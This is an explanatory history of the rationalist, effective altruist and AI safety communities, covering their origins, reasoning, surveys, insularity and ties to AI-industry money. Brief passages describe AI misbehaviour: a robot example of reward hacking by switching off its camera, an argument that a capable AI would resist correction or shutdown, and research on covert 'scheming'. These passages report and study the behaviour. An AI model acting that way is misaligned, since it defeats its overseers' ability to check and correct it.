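# The rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety communities, and the charge that they serve the AI industry

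## How the rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety communities began

The rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety communities overlap, and they brought the danger of advanced artificial intelligence, once an internet pastime, to the attention of governments and large companies. Rationalists, who are unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes, gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, to study and improve their own reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. AI safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, above all the loss of human control over it. People from all three communities helped to found, fund and staff the companies that now build the most capable AI systems, and critics of very different kinds conclude that the communities serve the technology industry. Defenders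 reply that the communities' fears are sincere and predate the companies.

The three communities began separately, with different founders, funding and initial concerns. Much of the later argument depends on who was involved in which community, and when.

### The rationalists

In the 1990s the Extropians mailing list brought together transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind. According to *A double feature on the Extropians*, its members were libertarians and optimists about technology, and included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical account that draws on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, traces the lineage of AI safety from eugenics through transhumanism to effective altruism. Nobody seriously disputes that the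 same people moved from the list to the later organisations, but the claim that they carried on ideas from eugenics is contested.

Yudkowsky wanted something more practical than Extropian debate. In April 1999, in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he announced a new mailing list for people who hoped to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". The Singularity is the point at which machines smarter than humans drive technological change faster than humans can follow. The list's charter ruled out discussion of ethics and of whether a given future was desirable in principle. Yudkowsky openly hoped to attract "Internet tycoons". He remarked that his fellow Singularitarians had plenty of brains but not enough money, and he expected to relax the entry standards for any interested millionaire. The document is strong evidence that he courted technology wealth early, but that wealth was supposed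 to serve the cause, whereas the later charge is that the communities serve the AI industry.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI, the founders meant to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. On the institute's tax form, which Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes, they said their purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so they had some notion of a benign machine from the start. In 2001 the institute began developing its own programming language for building such an AI, but gave it up two years later.

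Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, coming to think that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute turned most of its research to what the field now calls alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor the following winter, and held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006.

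Yudkowsky turned to teaching rationality as a way to find researchers. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he grew exasperated with people on his mailing list, SL4, who could not reason in ways he thought obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. He then did the research by himself but made less progress than he wanted, so he decided to teach the thinking skills first and find the researchers afterwards.

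He did this on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Hanson started in November 2006. The two of them were its main writers, and Bostrom was an early contributor. Yudkowsky posted almost daily, and the resulting essays, which readers call the Sequences, cover human error, probability, language, decision theory, morality and AI. Their central advice is to treat belief as a matter of degree. A person might be 60 per cent sure of a claim, rather than simply for or against it, and should change that number when evidence arrives. People mostly fail to do this because of cognitive biases, the systematic errors that psychologists had been cataloguing for decades. Psychologists soon found that many striking results of that era did not replicate. The hope that knowing about one's biases would make one markedly more successful has not held up well either, though the habit of putting numbers on beliefs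 has lasted much better.

In early 2009 Yudkowsky used the essays to start a new community blog, LessWrong, where anyone could post. By the end of the year the Singularity Institute was describing the site as "a key venue" for its recruitment. Yudkowsky built the community partly to find people to work on AI, so the worry about AI was there from the start, before the AI companies and their money arrived.

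In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction with a scientifically minded hero, through which several of the institute's larger donors first heard of the institute. In 2011 organisers filed the papers for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning techniques mostly in person. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of LessWrong's most popular writers, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013.

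Around 2013 LessWrong's best writers left for their own blogs, CFAR or the growing social scene in the Bay Area. Yudkowsky left too, to do AI research according to LessWrong's history, or to write fan fiction according to the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site. At its height LessWrong had drawn more than 15,000 page views a day, but by 2015 activity was a fraction of that and some users had declared the site dead. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took over and relaunched it on new software, with paid developers in place of volunteers. Activity then recovered, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. The team has since become Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit with wider ambitions for the community.

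A social network survived the lean years. In a 2016 passage that the Alignment Forum reproduces, Alexander described the community as people who met through the site and now befriend, employ and date one another. He compared it to a tribe that began with some existing differences, found a rallying flag and then developed a culture. This definition is based on social ties and leaves out shared beliefs almost entirely. That makes it hard to say who is a member, so general claims about what rationalists believe deserve some suspicion.

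### Effective altruism

Effective altruism began with an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), written during a famine in Bangladesh, asks what we owe a child who is drowning in shallow water. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by must wade in, even if it ruins a good suit. But people far away are also dying of preventable causes, and the price of the suit could help to save them. If distance makes no moral difference, then anyone who can relieve extreme suffering with little sacrifice is obliged to do so, and what most people regard as generosity is a duty. One can object that distance does matter, or ask where the obligation stops when there is always another child to save. Singer's readers in effective altruism mostly accepted the argument and went on to ask where to send the money.

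GiveWell began with that question. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, a group of colleagues in the finance industry looked for the best charities and found that hardly any good data existed. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left to do the research full time with money from the others. They could draw on randomised trials, like those used to test medicines, that economists had been running on anti-poverty programmes since the 1990s.

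Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculated that if he earned a professor's salary but kept living like a student, he could donate enough over his career to cure some 42,000 people of blindness, at about £24 each. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In the first year, 64 people joined and pledged a total of $21 million. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. One of its early recommendations was earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. From about 2015 the leading organisations put less emphasis on this, because money seemed plentiful after billionaires had committed large sums, while people able to do the work directly were scarce. The change encouraged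 members to take jobs working on the causes, including AI, rather than jobs in banks.

The name "effective altruism" came from a vote on what to call an organisation, as MacAskill recounts in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (2014). By autumn 2011 the Oxford groups wanted to hire staff and needed a legal umbrella, and they had no better term for people like themselves than "super-hardcore do-gooder". That December, seventeen people voted on a list of names that included the Rational Altruist Community, the Effective Utilitarian Community and the Big Visions Network, and the Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. MacAskill had thought "effective altruism" too abstract to catch on, and intended the Centre to have no public presence.

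An agreed definition of effective altruism took longer. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the answer. "The good" provisionally means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition favours no particular cause and obliges no one to give, because MacAskill wanted a concept that people of many moral views could adopt. It is therefore a poor guide to what the movement does, and finding that out requires looking at its budgets and its members' jobs.

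The largest funder was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which partnered with GiveWell in 2011. The partnership was named the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, became independent in 2017 and has been called Coefficient Giving since late 2025. GiveWell had funded only global health and development, but from about 2014 Open Philanthropy also funded work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

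Philosophers made the case for prioritising the far future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the future could hold so many happy lives that whatever affects their chance of existing matters enormously. Nick Beckstead wrote a doctoral thesis on the far future in 2013, and Ord and MacAskill wrote popular books on the theme in 2020 and 2022. Longtermism is their name for the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Most effective altruist funding in 2022 still went to other causes, with 34.3 per cent going to longtermism and existential risk.

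### How much effective altruism owes the rationalists

Jeff Kaufman, an early effective altruist, concludes in *When Did EA Start?* (2023) that there was no effective altruism movement at the beginning of 2008 but there was one by 2012. It formed from several strands, and the two strongest, GiveWell and the Oxford group, began largely separately from the rationalists. These two groups got their first money from colleagues in finance and from members' own salaries, and their first cause was global poverty.

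Early effective altruists who looked at the rationalists' cause were unpersuaded. Karnofsky talked and corresponded at length with the Singularity Institute and its supporters, and in May 2012 he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. MacAskill has recalled sitting through five-hour seminars on superintelligence at Bostrom's institute and deciding to build Giving What We Can instead, because he saw little that anyone could yet do about AI. Ord used to argue with LessWrong users over whether global health was the right focus. Even in 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, its staff wrote of "strong reservations" about the technical research they had reviewed.

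The communities were in contact from early on. From 2008 Ord, MacAskill and Carl Shulman were posting on Felicifia, a small forum for utilitarians that *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* counts among the movement's separate sources. Shulman also wrote for Overcoming Bias. According to *How old is the effective altruism movement?*, LessWrong held a contest in December 2010 for the best explanation of efficient charity, and Alexander won it. The movement's name also had earlier uses among rationalists. Readers of MacAskill's account pointed out that Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" in 2007, and that a page on the SL4 list's wiki was titled "EffectiveAltruism" in January 2003. Yudkowsky replied that this might be giving him too much credit. In 2013 the first EA Summit, a week in the Bay Area, brought together staff from GiveWell, CFAR, MIRI and the Oxford organisations, with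 Singer, Thiel and Karnofsky among the speakers.

Members still disagree about how much effective altruism owes to the rationalists. Kulveit (2024), in *Distancing EA from rationality is foolish*, argues that effective altruists took their norms of discussion and their stress on updating beliefs from the rationalists, and will lose these if they distance themselves carelessly. One person who replied thought the useful part of rationalism was ordinary cognitive psychology, which anyone could learn from psychologists. Another thought rationalists were often not very rational in practice, and too open to racism and sexism. Elsewhere, a member who joined in Sydney in about 2014 remembers the local rationalists as one of several groups that shared events to raise attendance, with no more influence than the transhumanists. A middle view is that both movements grew out of the same earlier crowd,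 so it is wrong to describe one as indebted to the other.

This is partly history and partly reputation management. Kulveit was writing when a number of effective altruists wanted distance from the rationalists, which gave them a reason to remember little contact. MacAskill had less reason than most to flatter LessWrong, and he has described effective altruism as the confluence of three movements: GiveWell, Giving What We Can and LessWrong. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that rationalists played no part. In *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, an early member who attended both kinds of meetups recalls LessWrong as one of the best places to discuss effective altruist ideas before the movement had a name.

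Effective altruism probably got its concern with poverty, and the means to act on it, from Singer, GiveWell and Oxford, and its worry about AI and much of its way of arguing through the rationalists and Bostrom. Critics who accuse it of serving AI companies are therefore talking about the later and more widely shared part of the movement, and their charge hardly applies to the people who buy bed nets.

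### AI safety becomes a profession

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at the University of Oxford in 2005 and studied threats to humanity as a whole until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine much cleverer than people might pursue a badly chosen goal very competently, and that its makers might then be unable to correct it. The book sold 200,000 copies, though MacAskill would have guessed one or two thousand.

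Computer scientists began to take part in large numbers the next year. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as a landmark. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised it to bring AI researchers together with people outside the field who were already worried about AI. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. By then the University of California, Berkeley, had a Center for Human-Compatible AI. The AI Now Institute, which became a centre for research on AI's present social effects, opened in the same period. The later hostility between AI safety and AI ethics was not yet obvious, and the paper lists the two centres side by side as products of one wave of concern.

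What the field lacked was a list of problems that an ordinary machine-learning researcher could work on. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) provided one. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, who would later co-found Anthropic. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats the paper as the step that turned philosophical worries into a technical programme, and one can see why from its running example, a cleaning robot:

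- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker.
- Reward hacking: paid for seeing no mess, it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: its owner cannot check every room, so it has to learn from very little feedback.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new mopping techniques without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

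People can find these problems interesting without having a view on the Singularity or the year 3000, and that changed who could join. Growth was slow at first. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described a nascent community that had no conference of its own and met at workshops attached to the big AI conferences.

The early field was also close-knit. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied it as ethnographers, observing its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their finding that a small group with roots in effective altruism and longtermism relied heavily on trust and reputation, had outsized influence on policy, and risked groupthink. This is a fair warning about the people they studied, but it describes the present field less well. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports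 that AI safety has since widened to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in response to such criticism. Companies, universities and government institutes now employ people to test models and write safety rules. Many of them came from machine learning, computer security or public policy and are neither rationalists nor effective altruists. Their number is uncertain, so it is unclear how much the beliefs of effective altruists show about what AI safety researchers want.

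MIRI's leaders spent the mid-2010s on mathematics but had lost confidence in that work by 2020. They now campaign for a halt to all AI development until somebody solves alignment. Yudkowsky, who set out in 1999 to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, has become one of the best-known people trying to prevent it. He and MIRI's Nate Soares argue for the halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

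In 2023, *Time* published allegations of sexual harassment and abuse among effective altruists. Former members have described abusive, cult-like groups among the rationalists, and US prosecutors have charged people associated with the "Zizians", a small group that broke away from the Bay Area rationalists, over several killings. *Rationalists* (Kleske 2026) and *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan 2026) count this history against the communities' claim to public trust, but it isn't evidence for or against the charge that they serve the AI industry.

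### What "serving the industry" can mean

People who make that charge often mean quite different things by it, and evidence that would sink one version leaves another untouched.

Some critics allege a deliberate plan, in which the warnings are advertising or a lobbying tactic and the people who issue them know it. This version of the charge requires intent, so sincerity is a real defence against it. Duncan quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Because he was leaving, Coxon had less reason than most to protect the company. But he can speak only for the colleagues he knew, and staff may sincerely believe a message that executives find convenient.

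Others mean an effect that nobody intended. Rao (2026) makes this kind of argument in *EA Safety*, although he objects more to the communities' growing power than to corporate profit. He has friends in the communities, credits them with integrity and thinks their stated aims are mostly good. He thinks the harm comes from a strong urge to act, combined with a style of reasoning that handles uncertainty well inside a model but hardly ever doubts the model itself. Applied to industry, the claim would be that honest warnings attracted talent and money to the AI companies, or produced laws that suit them. Showing that the warnings were sincere would not refute this claim. It depends on what happened and what would have happened without the warnings, which is much harder to establish.

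The remaining version concerns dependence. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, contends that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to oppose them. This can be true even if nobody lies and the warnings are correct, because people who owe their salaries, their friends or their next job to a company may become a little slower to criticise it. The evidence would be a pattern of findings that are softer than the data, demands that stop short of what the speaker privately thinks necessary, and subjects that nobody takes up. A single report from a dependent organisation, whether damaging or timid, does not settle the question. Most of the pattern would lie in what people chose not to publish, which outsiders can seldom see.

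## The ideas and members the three communities share

Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers reason in similar ways. Some of that reasoning can lead a sincere person to take money from the technology industry or a job at an AI company, and can lead another person to campaign to shut that company down.

### Belief, value and the choice of causes

Rationalists use Bayes' theorem to revise their degrees of belief. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a charity's programme works, and then a trial reports success. Such trials report success 80 per cent of the time when a programme works and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Out of 100 such programmes, trials would report success for 16 that work and 8 that don't, so the donor should now be two-thirds sure that this one works.

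Knowing the rule doesn't make people good at using it. In a 2024 survey, about 240 LessWrong users guessed the number of rail stations in Tokyo and gave, on average, a 20 per cent chance that their guess was within 10 per cent of the true figure. None of the guesses was that close. One odd question is a poor test of calibration, but the result is a reason not to take the community's confidence in its own numbers at face value.

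Members use expected value to turn degrees of belief into decisions. This means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 people counts for as much as saving ten for certain. Most members also value strangers as much as neighbours, and many extend this concern to animals and to people not yet born. In the LessWrong survey, 62 per cent of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the family of moral views in which the rightness of an act depends on its results.

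Effective altruists compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which they can write as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The last factor, neglectedness, often dominates. An extra $1 million enlarges a $10 million field by 10 per cent and a $10 billion field by 0.01 per cent, so the bigger field must score a thousand times higher on the other two factors combined to deserve the money. AI safety was once a tiny field, but it now has training programmes and well-paid jobs. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill therefore uses the same reasoning to encourage people to work on other subjects, such as the welfare of AI systems, coups that AI makes easier, and the governance of space.

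The three communities consider AI important because they believe it could escape human control, an idea older than any of them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines could "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and come to dominate them. The modern argument runs roughly as follows. Engineers train present-day AI systems by rewarding good behaviour rather than by writing in a goal, and several different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. A system that ends up with the wrong goal may understand what its makers wanted and still not pursue it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach if the system is switched off, so a very capable system would have a reason to resist correction. Each step is disputable, but the argument does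 not require the machine to be malicious or conscious, and people who dismiss it as science fiction usually have a different argument in mind.

### The expected-value case for preventing extinction

About 8 billion people are alive. A project that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million, say from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent, saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The 8,000 is an average, since the project will almost certainly make no difference but has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody.

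GiveWell has in recent years estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. At $5,000 per life, saving 8,000 lives would cost $40 million, so the extinction project is the better use of money if it costs less than that.

Counting future people greatly increases the number of people to consider. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, 10^16 people are still to come. Bostrom has used this figure and considers it conservative because it leaves out people who might live beyond Earth.

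| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut | Cost of saving as many at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 | $40 million |
| Future people too | 10^16 | 10 billion | $50 trillion |

An advocate might reach the one-in-a-million figure by supposing that 10,000 people, working on AI risk for their whole careers, could together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. An average career would then lower it by one in a million. This figure is the weak part of the calculation, because the 10,000 people and the one percentage point are both guesses that no trial can check. If the figure is right, the first row of the table makes an average career worth $40 million in bed nets, far more than most bankers could ever donate. The calculation also shows that a person can put AI first without being a longtermist.

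One objection is that expected value is a poor guide when probabilities are tiny. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. If the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, however unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise. The second row of the table has this flaw. With 10^16 lives at stake, a $40 million project would match bed nets even if it lowered the risk by only about one in a trillion, and nobody can tell a reduction that small from none.

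Defenders answer that the danger is not remote. In the LessWrong survey, the median respondent put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30 per cent. Each individual's contribution is tiny, but so is a voter's in a national election, and few people think voting is irrational for that reason alone. This is a good defence of a whole field that plausibly makes a difference, but a weaker defence of a speculative project whose supporters point only to the size of the future.

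A more damaging objection is that nobody can be sure whether a project lowers the risk or raises it. Suppose a project has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected saving among people alive today falls from 8,000 lives to 160, which is what $800,000 spent on bed nets would save. If the chance of lowering the risk is just under 50 per cent, the expected saving is negative. Bed nets can have unforeseen effects too, but researchers have measured how many children survive because of them. Safety research that also makes AI more useful, or a careful company that pushes its rivals to hurry, could plausibly either lower or raise the risk.

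Some philosophers also hold that failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. On that view, the calculation should include only the 8,000 people, not the 10^16.

Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises answers from about 1,850 people to the 2024 EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Respondents who endorsed the more adventurous parts of this reasoning, such as longtermism, risk neutrality and low-probability, high-impact projects, gave AI risk a higher priority, while those who deferred to mainstream experts gave it a lower one. But around 70 per cent of all respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health and poverty that highly. They would give 35 per cent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 36.6 per cent to helping people in the near term.

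### From these ideas to an AI company

Earning to give makes a large salary morally useful. MacAskill estimates that technical safety researchers at some employers can start on about $1 million a year, including equity. Someone who donated half of that would save 100 lives a year at $5,000 each, while doing work they also believe is important. In the 2024 EA Survey, 15 per cent of respondents named earning to give as their main career strategy, up from 10.2 per cent in 2022. It was more common among respondents less engaged with the movement, so the members who rely on high salaries are mostly not the ones who run its organisations.

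Cause neutrality, the refusal to favour any cause before comparing them, may also make people less uncomfortable about where money comes from, because it teaches them to ask only where a dollar does the most good. To someone who thinks this way, turning down a technology fortune that could pay for safety research looks like vanity. This reasoning leaves out the money's effect on the recipient's own judgement, which belongs in the calculation but is about the hardest consequence to estimate.

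The communities also share the hope that careful people will build advanced AI first. The argument is that if somebody is going to build it anyway, the world is safer when the builders worry about it. According to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, many effective altruists have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could greatly benefit humanity but could also destroy it.

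Ideas are only part of the explanation, because many members were already in technology. In the LessWrong survey, 58 per cent worked or studied in computing, including 15 per cent in AI. Many of them would have taken jobs at technology companies even if nobody had written about existential risk.

Members who share the same premises give opposite advice when they disagree about the facts. MIRI's leaders think that the present course almost certainly ends in disaster, so they consider nearly any delay worthwhile. People who put the risk lower, or who doubt that governments could enforce a halt, think a pause would mean losing good years or letting someone more reckless take the lead. MacAskill, who wants members to work on many problems besides loss of control, concedes that his case may look very weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is highly likely.

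They disagree just as sharply about working inside the companies. One campaigner has told fellow effective altruists that their AI safety work is in effect a talent programme for Anthropic, because people who train for safety work keep ending up at the companies, whatever their other options. Another member replied that effective altruists made up more than 80 per cent of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on, and usually less than a quarter of the companies' trust and safety teams. Both were generalising from people they knew.

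### How far the memberships overlap

The EA Survey and the LessWrong survey are the best available measures of who belongs to these communities, but neither uses a random sample. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited anyone who was "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely", and included a link to share. Rethink Priorities says that nobody knows the movement's true make-up, so nobody can tell how well the sample reflects it. A volunteer runs the LessWrong survey and promoted it less than usual in 2024, when it drew 279 people, compared with 3,083 in 2016.

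| | EA Survey 2024 | LessWrong survey 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | 279 |
| Men | 69% | 81% |
| Women | 26% | 12% |
| White | 75% | 82% |
| Average age | 32 | 32 |
| Libertarian | 7% | 28% |

The two groups are similar in age and race but differ a good deal in politics. About 70 per cent of the effective altruists placed themselves on the left or centre-left. The average age of effective altruists was 27 in 2014 and has risen since.

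In the LessWrong survey, 26 per cent of respondents called themselves members of the effective altruism community, 31 per cent chose "sorta" and 43 per cent said no. For the AI alignment community, the figures were 24, 29 and 47 per cent. The modern worry about AI took shape on LessWrong, yet nearly half of the respondents did not consider themselves part of the field that works on it. This is evidence against treating the three communities as one.

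Ten years ago it would have been easier to treat these communities as one group. In 2014, 39 per cent of EA Survey respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, then the largest single source. By 2024 that share had fallen below 10 per cent, and the largest sources were personal contacts, at 17.9 per cent, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, at 15.8 per cent. Among the newest members, 80,000 Hours accounted for almost a quarter. Rationalist writing still matters more than these figures suggest, since about a fifth of respondents said LessWrong had been important in getting them involved, and a quarter said the same of Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Scott Alexander's earlier blog.

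The last figure shows how much recruitment affects such surveys. About 15 per cent of respondents had reached the EA Survey through Astral Codex Ten. When Rethink Priorities left these respondents out, the share who called the blog important fell from 25.4 to 16.8 per cent. Leaving out people who came to the survey through 80,000 Hours lowered that organisation's share of first introductions from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent. The direction of the long-term trends is probably real, but differences of a few points from year to year may only reflect changes in recruitment.

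AI safety researchers are harder to count, because the field has no membership and no agreed boundary. AE Studio, a software company, ran the survey described in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* because the views and psychology of alignment researchers "seemed to be largely unexplored", and it released its data for others to analyse. But a survey of people who accept the label "alignment researcher" will miss many who test models for a government or write a company's safety rules. Nobody has a good estimate of how many of these people are effective altruists or rationalists.

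### The "AI safety epistemic community"

In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues warned of groupthink in the early AI safety field and examined how the field produces and spreads what it regards as knowledge. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of establishing what is true. According to a talk notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they examined four sites: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

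Ahmed and her colleagues open their qualitative study with an invented student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company, while reading safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. The student's moral purpose, career advice and technical reading all come from the same network, though nothing sinister happens at any stage. The researchers argue that members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so the network's ideas keep reaching public debate even when outsiders criticise them.

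This is a convincing account of how one kind of person enters the field. It cannot show how common such people are, because the researchers chose sites where the community is densest instead of sampling the field. They also chose not to examine parallel groups such as AI ethics, so readers cannot tell whether AI safety is more closed than other young research fields. Many LessWrong users say they belong to neither the effective altruist nor the AI safety community, which is some evidence against the claim that the three communities have merged.

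Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives more detail about how the closure works. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the network the article criticises, which makes the criticism more credible. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a research team, told the reporter that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must first win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has collected the reasons that researchers outside universities give for avoiding academic venues. One was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

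They also have better reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time given how fast AI develops. Peer review in computer science is also in a poor state, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to write their reviews.

The drawback is that errors may last longer. *Transformer* describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, with attempts to teach apes language about fifty years ago. Researchers who badly wanted to find language in apes read too much into what the animals did. The paper treats scheming as a serious concern, but points out that most of the studies reporting it come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon. *Epistemic Norms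 for AI Safety and Alignment Research* adds a small piece of evidence from a pilot, which checked ten alignment papers and found no replication, outside audit or other independent test of any paper's central claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share that have had such a test could be as high as 28 per cent. One person judged the papers, and the pilot had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning.

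The networks are also denser in some places than in others. *Transformer* says it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Among all LessWrong survey respondents, 65 per cent never attend the site's meetups, 13 per cent have definitely found a job or an employee through the community, and 9 per cent have had a relationship with someone they met there. The close-knit world that critics describe exists mainly in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and most forum readers are outside it. But the researchers, funders and company staff who make the decisions are concentrated inside it, so the argument about closeness to industry should be about them.

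### Dropping the name

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the best-known example of earning to give, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) found that satisfaction with the effective altruism community had fallen and that 39 per cent of respondents had become less engaged.

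Many people then stopped using the name. Some local groups chose neutral names but kept the same causes. MacAskill writes that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses, and some people in AI safety now call effective altruism a "legacy movement". In 2025, 80,000 Hours made AI its focus. In a month-by-month summary of that year's discussions on the EA Forum, Brooks places a debate about the "soul of EA" just before June.

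A group or person can drop the label for honest reasons. A group that wants to work with soldiers, trade unionists and conservative politicians gains little from a name that suggests academic philosophy, and a machine-learning engineer who worries about AI may never have held the wider views associated with the label.

Members who regret the change worry less about reputation than about what happens to people who hide their aims to gain influence. Someone who works on respectable, low-stakes questions in order to be taken seriously may come to care mostly about being taken seriously, or may hire colleagues who never shared the original purpose. One such critic reports meeting several graduates of a popular AI safety course who seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. Others argue that AI will raise moral questions that common sense does not answer, such as whether AI systems should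 have rights, and that a field with so much money and hype needs a community that rewards people for resisting both. Defenders of the change reply that people can behave well without belonging to an explicitly moral movement, which is true, but it leaves open what would replace the movement.

MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism with an obvious stake in its survival, thinks the attempt to protect the brand has failed and has driven away good discussion. He would rather members said what they believe and accepted the controversy. He also quotes a list of influential people in AI safety whom another effective altruist considers at least "EA-adjacent". The list includes Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka, who come from the rationalist side. A definition that loose lets effective altruists claim credit for nearly any good work in the field and lets their critics blame them for nearly anything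 a company does.

The effective altruism movement is still active. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report in *CEA is growing again* that 25 per cent more people took part in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025 than in 2024. The Centre is describing its own success, though, and attendance figures don't show how many former members have quietly left.

Opponents have also kept the name in use. Forlini reports that in September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and under secretary Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The officials were arguing against AI regulation, and they applied the label to people who worry about AI, whether or not those people call themselves effective altruists.

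## The money and people that link them to technology companies

Donors with technology fortunes have funded much of the work of effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and several of them were early backers of the companies that build advanced AI. Critics and defenders of the communities cite largely the same grants, investments and jobs.

### Fortunes from Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency

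Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, exists mainly to give away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story reprinted by AsiaOne. The money has gone to global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community. In July 2026 the funder raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

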